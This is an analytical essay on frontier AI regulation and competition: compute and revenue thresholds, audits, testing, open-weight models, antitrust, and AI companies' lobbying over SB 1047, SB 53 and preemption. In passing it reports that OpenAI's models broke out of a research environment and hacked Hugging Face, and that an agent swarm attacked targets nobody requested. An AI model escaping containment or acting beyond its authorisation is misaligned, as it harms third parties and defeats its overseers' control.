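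Illinois's audit requirement is the duty most likely to hurt a growing company. From 2028, a developer must start having audits within 90 days of first qualifying as large. The auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial stake in the developer, and few organisations meet both conditions. In 2025 a California Assembly committee delayed a proposed audit requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and the final law dropped the requirement. If auditors are still scarce in 2028, a company that has just reached $500 million will be bidding against OpenAI and Google for their time.

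Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that some start-ups dispute that a revenue threshold frees them from higher compliance burdens, and advises legislators to look at what companies actually experience. He doesn't specify the burdens. A bank or hospital may ask every AI supplier for documents that the law requires only from large ones, and investors may want a young company to prepare for the rules before they apply to it. An exemption wouldn't remove these costs, but they are probably smaller than the cost of full compliance. It would help if the companies published some figures.

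### What happens as training gets cheaper

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators count computation because developers have made models more capable with ever larger training runs, and greater capabilities bring greater risks. A computation threshold also exempts small companies without a separate exemption, because crossing it is expensive. At $2 an hour for a rented chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10^25 about $14 million. If compliance cost another $10 million, a company that can pay $140 million could probably afford it, but a company stretching to pay $14 million would see its bill rise by about 70%.

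Sacks therefore has a reason to object to a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure in a draft bill by Anthropic. In October 2026 he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

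Days later, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed information that weakens the comparison. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he argues that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models, and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

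McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. He admits that he can't see competitors' data, and he isn't neutral. Still, if leading models fall below 10^26, then 10^25 isn't absurdly far from the frontier. For start-ups, the exact threshold matters less than the limit to "large developers". Sacks's argument is strong if the 10^25 threshold has no firm revenue test attached, but with such a test, the small companies he describes have little to fear from it.

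Any fixed computation threshold will become outdated, and may come to miss some of the most capable models while covering many unremarkable ones. Better methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models that had taken different tests on a single scale, and estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, in about fifteen months developers could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*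 (2026) cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit challengers well, because companies further behind would be exempt. But a dangerous model doesn't become safe when somebody trains a bigger one. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will still be able to when it's two years old and several companies can build one as capable. People who worry about that kind of risk will want a fixed threshold, and they will have to accept that it covers more small companies every year.

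California has left the choice open by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds the measure excellent for research but points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company that relied heavily on that stage could build a very capable model and still stay within a limit on pretraining loss.

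### Disclosure, testing, licences and the power to block

Disclosure rules probably harm competition the least. A company that must publish a document can still release its model on the day it planned. Complying mostly takes staff time, and the state laws spare small companies most of that work.

Mandatory testing costs more. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Eric Miller objects in the Washington Examiner that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't support a complex compliance system. But a start-up that small will usually build on another company's model, and that company would be responsible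 for getting it tested. A start-up that trained its own model above the threshold would already have spent many millions of dollars on computing.

For a company with one product, the wait for a test result could matter more than the fee. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits three months has lost $30 million, several times any likely testing fee, while an established developer keeps selling its previous model. Sacks's prediction of queues is therefore a stronger objection than his point about fixed costs. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting deadlines for testers or giving small applicants public money. Amodei suggests that the government could authorise several private organisations to test models, which might shorten the wait. He also wants stricter tests for the strongest models, which would shift more of the delay to the leading developers.

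Licensing can be much worse, because an official decides who may enter the business at all. According to Erickson's column, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The board had to judge whether the public needed a new service, and existing airlines could always argue that it didn't. Incumbents would have fewer grounds for objecting to a new competitor if a licence depended only on published safety standards. New York and Illinois already forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a statement on file, but this is closer to registration than to the airline board's licensing. The statement mostly lists names, addresses and owners, and the fine for not having one is $1,000 a day.

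A government's power to block a release costs AI companies nothing until the government uses it or investors start to fear that it will. It should affect the leading companies most, since they are the first to build models with new and dangerous abilities. By the time a follower reaches the same level, testers may know what to look for and which safeguards work. But a company with one model can't survive a long block as easily as a company with ten.

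Much also depends on who holds the power. Kahn mentions that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, so a company that asks for strong government can't assume it will benefit. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four dangers he names, with protections against political favouritism. Without such limits, developers would have a strong incentive to compete for officials' goodwill, much as the traders Krueger described competed for import licences.

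### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it, monitor how they use it or stop them from removing its safeguards, and no revenue exemption solves that problem.

A disclosure law puts little extra burden on developers that release their models' weights. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect *unreleased* weights, but doesn't forbid them to release any. They must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and a developer that can't monitor its users will have fewer to report because it will discover fewer.

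Safety tests would be much harder for open-weight developers to pass. Suppose two models could both give expert help with a biological weapon. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, and a tester might reasonably judge the result safe enough. An open-weight developer can't rely on any of these measures, so its model must lack the dangerous ability or have safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Amodei's June essay says that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models fail to meet high standards, but nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, so a sensible regulator would be slower to approve one.

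Critics understandably find this convenient for Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company opposes a ban in name but wants to prohibit whatever makes such models good. Amodei replies that he supports testing open-weight models only as they get closer to the frontier, and that pacing the best models would help open-weight challengers catch up. He also argues that open weights spread power less than people suppose, because whoever has the most chips still gets the most out of the models.

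Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, which makes the rules harsher for such models but also makes a dangerous one harder to contain. So the unequal burden doesn't show that the safety argument is a pretext. The burden still hurts competition, since free models limit what closed developers can charge, and a rule that blocked the best of them would remove some of that pressure. Whether the added safety justifies the lost competition depends on how dangerous the particular model is, which a tester can at least try to measure.

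### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Amodei's plan for the leading developers to slow down together raises a separate difficulty, because competitors would have to agree with one another. He has written that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled these discussions.

Companies can form a cartel without fixing prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The agreement spared each company the expense of outdoing the others. AI developers that delayed their next models could gain similarly by selling the current ones for longer and spending less on replacements.

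To profit from this, the companies would have to keep one another from cheating and keep other firms from taking their customers. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier developer would prevent cheating rather well. They are meant to do that, and a safety agreement does little good if nobody can verify it, but the evaluators would also make a cartel more stable.

Outsiders are a bigger obstacle. Erickson's column puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. (He says Claude wrote nearly all of it, so the figure deserves some caution.) If the leaders alone paused for three months while everyone else kept going at the same speed, the gap would shrink to about one month. The followers might also slow down, since they learn from the leaders' models. Even so, such a pause would be a poor way to protect a lead.

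A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies wouldn't do much for safety if the followers soon built the models that the leaders had held back. To be effective, it would eventually have to stop the followers at the same point. If the limit is a fixed level of capability, followers can catch up and then compete with the leaders on equal terms, which is good for customers. But if the limit is on how fast each company may improve, the leaders keep their lead, and the plan would deserve much of the suspicion that Sacks and the left-wing critics have expressed.

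The companies also may not need an agreement. If Congress set the limit by law, each company could obey it without consulting its rivals, and nobody would have to suspend antitrust law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's November principles for legislation include a "speed limit" meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. But legislation is slow, and the companies may want to act before it passes. A narrow antitrust exemption with an expiry date could then let them share test results and agree on safety conditions for release, with officials present. Discussing prices and customers would remain as illegal as before.

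### What earlier rules did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides the best recent evidence of how a technology law can affect small companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

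The measured effect on apps was larger. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States. They found that after GDPR, young European technology firms raised less money, in fewer deals, than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

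These numbers don't apply directly to the AI laws. GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including an amateur with one free app, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. GDPR would be a closer comparison for a law that covered every AI developer, but none of the three states has passed one.

The websites' behaviour is more relevant. They couldn't easily tell which suppliers complied with the law, and big names may have seemed safer. A bank choosing between an audited AI developer and an exempt start-up might likewise see the audited developer as safer. If so, the start-up would lose customers because of the exemption, even though it saved money, and might be better off with the option of a cheap voluntary audit.

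Drug regulation is a better guide to the effects of mandatory testing, and Amodei himself compares frontier models to drugs, as well as to cars and aeroplanes. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new medicines worked. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in a 1990 study that drug regulation badly hurt research productivity at smaller American firms, while the largest firms lost little productivity and gained sales because they had less competition. Drug trials take far longer than any test AI companies have proposed for their models. In his June essay, Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and complains that this is too slow for the medicines he expects AI to discover. A test that takes a few weeks and applies only to the most capable models should do much less harm to small developers, provided it doesn't become longer or extend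 to less capable models.

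## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for, in public and in private?

An executive who tells a Senate hearing that AI needs regulation hasn't committed to any particular rule. Letters to legislators and minutes of meetings are more informative, because they show companies arguing about specific clauses. A company can want regulation and still oppose a bill it thinks is badly written without being hypocritical. It looks worse if a company praises regulation for years but resists every binding rule that might become law.

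### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May and June 2023 Altman toured world capitals and told audiences and heads of government that AI needed global regulation. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI.

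In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the language model it was then selling. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have put systems in the high-risk class if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted to make safety updates without a lengthy new assessment, and sought exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

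OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but objected to proposals to make them a legal minimum. Perrigo quotes an unnamed Commission source who said, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

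The dates make this somewhat less damning. OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for licences. Altman wanted licences only above a certain level of capability, and GPT-3 was not a dangerous model. So the two positions are compatible, although it was convenient for OpenAI to want strict rules for future models and light ones for the models it already sold. Altman was also open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, and then took the threat back.

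Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to loosen the Act, arguing that its strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose models. This would have moved costs from some of the world's largest companies to their customers, many of them smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the usual promise to protect start-ups.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, was stricter than OpenAI had proposed in 2022. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

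Critics allege that Anthropic's representatives in Europe privately opposed making safety policies compulsory, using the same talking points as OpenAI. Their sources are unnamed European policymakers and non-profit staff, so this is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's own paper.

### Who opposed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to make frontier developers take precautions against catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them, and the attorney general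 could have sued before any harm occurred. Wiener said the bill would write into law promises that the companies had already made to the White House.

Business groups objected early. In March a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber (2024)) told senators that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that a state law would add confusion. Investors campaigned more loudly. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website on which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill included penalties for perjury, but they applied only to developers who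 lied to the state.

Both investors presented the bill as a scheme by the leading AI companies to keep out competition, but no large technology company publicly supported it. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, IBM as opposed, and Meta as having "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it directly or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member doesn't necessarily share its trade group's position. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, which the bill would have covered.

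This is probably the best piece of evidence against the theory that large AI companies want strict rules to hold back small ones. The bill exempted nearly every start-up, so a company hoping to burden its small rivals would have gained little from it. But this is also good evidence for the safety advocates' accusation that companies praise regulation in general but oppose specific bills.

In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a plan that included licences for the most powerful models. A year later the company opposed SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) notes that Microsoft, Google and Meta all sent lawmakers long letters but said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, which are hard to attack as a burden on innovation.

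Meta was more consistent, since it had not asked for licences. In a five-page letter to Wiener, a Meta executive complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gave away its Llama models and could not shut down or control other people's copies. Its state policy manager said Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but not his approach (Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

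OpenAI waited until 21 August, when the bill was close to a final vote, to write to Wiener. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would make and enforce the rules. Wiener also pointed out that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so they couldn't have avoided it by moving away.

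OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more convincing if it had been backing a comparable federal bill. It named three federal bills that it supported, but none would have required it to do anything before releasing a model. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models by voluntary agreement, and the others would have funded research and education. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could take away a developer's licence.

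The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have been covered, called it "a tough call" but thought California should pass it (Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024)).

### What Anthropic asked for

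In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it listed.

It accepted that large developers should have to publish a safety protocol, but wanted each company to decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor protocol would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

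Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its executives had spent months writing its safety policy, and when the company first applied the policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities. It said a state office with no experience of building models could easily require the wrong things. On liability, it argued that courts wouldn't blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent that. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try.

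Erickson's complaint that Amodei leaves product liability out of his programme doesn't fit Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company called liability "the core of the proposal". But it proposed liability only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and lawsuits are a poor deterrent against disasters of that size. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its value is little worse for it than one that just bankrupts it. This is the main reason for enforcing precautions before anything goes wrong, and Anthropic doesn't address it in its letter.

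Many of the other requests were smaller. Anthropic wanted to:

- abolish the Frontier Model Division and remove the references to perjury
- protect only those whistleblowers who reported false statements about a protocol or breaches of it
- extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days
- delete a rule that made cloud companies collect information about customers who bought large amounts of computing power, because federal requirements already covered this

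Critics noticed that the rule on cloud customers would have affected Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, far more than Anthropic itself.

On 15 August Wiener accepted many of these changes. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm or when the public faced an imminent threat. People who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would be exempt, a limit close to the one Anthropic had suggested.

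ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* describes some observers' concern that Wiener had given away too much and let technology companies weaken the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI opposed the bill for a different reason, saying the changes were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

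Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the cost of compliance. It still worried about compulsory audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and pointed out that legislators had not changed the 72-hour deadline, the whistleblower clause or the rule on cloud customers. Newspapers noted that the letter did not endorse the bill.

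### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9 (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Meta promptly restated its opposition (CalMatters, 2024). Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had already asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

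Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September for different reasons from those most companies had given. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

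If Newsom meant what he wrote in his veto message, the bill failed partly because it spared small developers, which makes the complaint that it threatened start-ups seem even stranger. But a governor who had given in to industry pressure would be unlikely to say so in a veto message, so we can't tell from his explanation how much the lobbying mattered.

### Two accounts of Anthropic's part

In December 2026 Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's record in a long post on X, translated in full into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He recalls concluding in early 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. By his account, Anthropic was not yet large enough to count, and the companies that were hated the bill far more than most legislation. He spent several hours a day on the bill for weeks, wrote alternative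 versions himself, and drafted most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and, he thinks, nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He also called Newsom to repeat the company's cautious support.

Amodei says an investor, whom he doesn't name, made a mafia-style threat against Anthropic to get it to oppose the bill outright. He also blames safety advocates, who he believes unintentionally helped create the coalition that opposed AI regulation in 2025 and 2026 by pushing a bill that was too strong and turning it into a fight between camps.

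Critics in the safety movement think Anthropic first tried to kill the bill and then to weaken it. They say its leaders told employees that state laws were a bad idea in general and softened their position only when staff objected. That claim rests on unnamed sources, but other parts of their case are public. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, said the July amendments would have given several committees a new chance to block the bill, and called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". Anthropic answered that it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. The critics also count eight of Anthropic's nine main requests as wholly or partly granted, yet the company never asked Newsom to sign the bill. They suspect it wanted its employees to think it supported the bill and its investors to think it did not.

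In its letters, Anthropic supported punishing companies that lied about their protocols or failed to follow them, even before any harm occurred, though some critics say it opposed all such enforcement. But it also asked legislators to give up the state's power to decide whether a protocol was good enough. Without that power, a company could write a weak protocol and follow it perfectly. It is fair for Amodei to call this a compromise and for his critics to say it removed the most demanding part of the bill.

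His claim that the original bill had no chance can't be checked. The amended version failed too, which might mean that the concessions were pointless or that, as he says, the other companies' opposition was decisive. Anthropic seems to have acted more like a company that wanted a weaker law than one that wanted no law. It could have joined OpenAI in opposing the bill, but instead it wrote to the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Still, it didn't plainly ask him to sign, as it could have if passing the bill had been its priority.

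### Preemption and the state laws that followed

After the veto, many companies asked Congress to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A company that wants one national standard for convenience might accept either a strict or a lenient ceiling, but one that wants state laws blocked with no federal rules in their place is asking for no regulation.

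The ten-year moratorium that Anthropic called "too blunt" in 2025 was close to such a ceiling. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws and put no federal safety rules in their place. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025, citing unnamed people, that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. In July the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders failed to revive the idea in a defence bill later that year, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then proposed legislation that would preempt state laws and create no new regulator. AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this framework as not yet enacted.

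OpenAI had asked for preemption before the moratorium was proposed. In March 2025 the White House invited comments on its plans for AI, and OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. Two months later Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing a model. That is very hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for a licensing agency, unless he had changed his mind about the danger or the politics. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also asked the White House for preemption of state rules on developing models. Andreessen Horowitz thought governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development, a position it had taken since before SB 1047.

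Anthropic's record here is better but imperfect. Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, although he wanted states to limit themselves to narrow transparency rules in the meantime. He says the company later spent heavily to stop other attempts at preemption. Critics, again citing unnamed sources, allege that in December 2024 Clark urged a Republican congressman to preempt state laws. Amodei admits that the preemption language in a draft bill leaked in October 2026 was too broad.

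California tried again with SB 53, the disclosure law. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company said it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had made certain agreements with federal or European authorities. After the bill passed, both OpenAI and Meta spoke of it politely. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field, so they had less to fear from it than from SB 1047.

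SB 53 looks much like the proposal in Anthropic's July 2024 letter without the liability clause, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned against stopping at transparency, because a company could then declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He now says that Anthropic drafted a stronger version first, and that Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large company, which he does not name, would stay neutral.

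In June 2025 Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act could lead to multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which are small only compared with companies like OpenAI or Google. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, accused Clark of scaremongering. Legislators later cut the maximum fines by 90%. A year after Clark's warning, Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Both statements may be accurate, since the company could have opposed an early version and supported a later one, but Amodei's summary omits Clark's earlier criticism.

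Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing Illinois's SB 315, which he considers the strongest AI law in the country. He adds that the success of SB 53 allowed the company to promote stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence. But SB 315 requires independent audits, which had been one of Anthropic's concerns about SB 1047, and supporting it is at least what one would expect from a company that thought SB 1047 was premature rather than wrong.

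### Chinese models and chip exports

In their March 2025 comments to the White House, the companies also asked for help against foreign competitors. OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese-made models that endangered privacy or security.

This request resembles the oil quotas that Stigler studied. National security is the official reason, and domestic producers would gain if a cheap foreign substitute disappeared. Stigler's method is to look for a cheaper policy that serves the same purpose. If Chinese companies' apps send Americans' data to China, a government could restrict those apps. But many Chinese models are open-weight, and an American company that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send data anywhere. Hidden flaws in such models are a more plausible danger,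 but a ban on using them in government and critical infrastructure would address much of that danger. The main additional effect of a general ban would be to remove free alternatives to OpenAI's products.

Anthropic concentrated on chips. It asked the government to tighten export controls to make it harder for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips, and to fund efforts against smuggling. Google thought the controls planned at the time would burden American cloud companies too heavily. Microsoft publicly asked for looser limits on sales to friendly countries, where it was building data centres. The cloud companies' positions closely matched their business interests.

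Anthropic's position on export controls also served its commercial interests, since weaker Chinese developers mean less competition. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that Amodei's policy programme benefits the company commercially and politically. Yao and Guo think compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little because it already tests its models, and they interpret his support for export controls as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. They also note a problem for this reading, which is that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Because the company couldn't easily separate users by nationality, it had to disable both models for everyone.

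The political explanation is the weaker of the two. The administration had been allowing Nvidia to sell more chips to China, and Sacks had attacked Anthropic for wanting exporters to ask permission, so demanding tighter controls was a poor way to please either. Commercial advantage remains a possible motive, although Amodei has argued for years that authoritarian governments would misuse powerful AI.

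The table compares each company's public statements with what it has asked for formally or in private. Asterisks mark claims based on unnamed sources.

| Company | Public position | Formal or private position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models (2023); shared limits on superintelligence (2026) | Lighter EU duties (2022); against SB 1047 (2024); for preemption and a ban on some Chinese models (2025) | Gained much of what it wanted in the EU's 2023 text; SB 1047 vetoed; no federal preemption law |
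| Anthropic | Compulsory testing (2023); transparency first (2025); power to block models (2026) | Narrower SB 1047, then qualified approval (2024); for SB 53 and tighter chip controls (2025) | Many amendments, then a veto; SB 53 passed; government loosened some chip controls |
| Google | Standards body and a global pact (2026) | Against SB 1047 unless amended (2024); for preemption (2025); for the moratorium* | SB 1047 vetoed; moratorium failed |
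| Microsoft | Licences (2023); "no path forward without regulation" (2026) | Lighter EU duties; against SB 1047 (2024); for the moratorium* | SB 1047 vetoed; moratorium failed |
| Meta | Safe development, with freedom for open models | Against SB 1047 (2024); for the moratorium*; refused the EU code (2025) | SB 1047 vetoed; moratorium failed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Regulate harmful uses, not development | Against SB 1047 (2024); for preemption (2025) | SB 1047 vetoed; no federal preemption law |

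### The calls for binding limits in 2026

The federal government acted first in 2026, when President Trump signed an order on 2 June encouraging developers to voluntarily give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential, so outsiders could not know what the companies had agreed to or what they had asked for in return. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to release the framework.

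Later in June, Amodei published his proposal for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, he had written that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew which precautions worked. He changed his position almost exactly on that schedule, which makes it harder to dismiss the change as a response to the mood of 2026. But he had already told the Senate in July 2023, when no bill was near, that models should have to pass tests before release. He then objected to strict rules when California came close to passing them, and supported them again when AI had become more dangerous.

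In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack in the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction.

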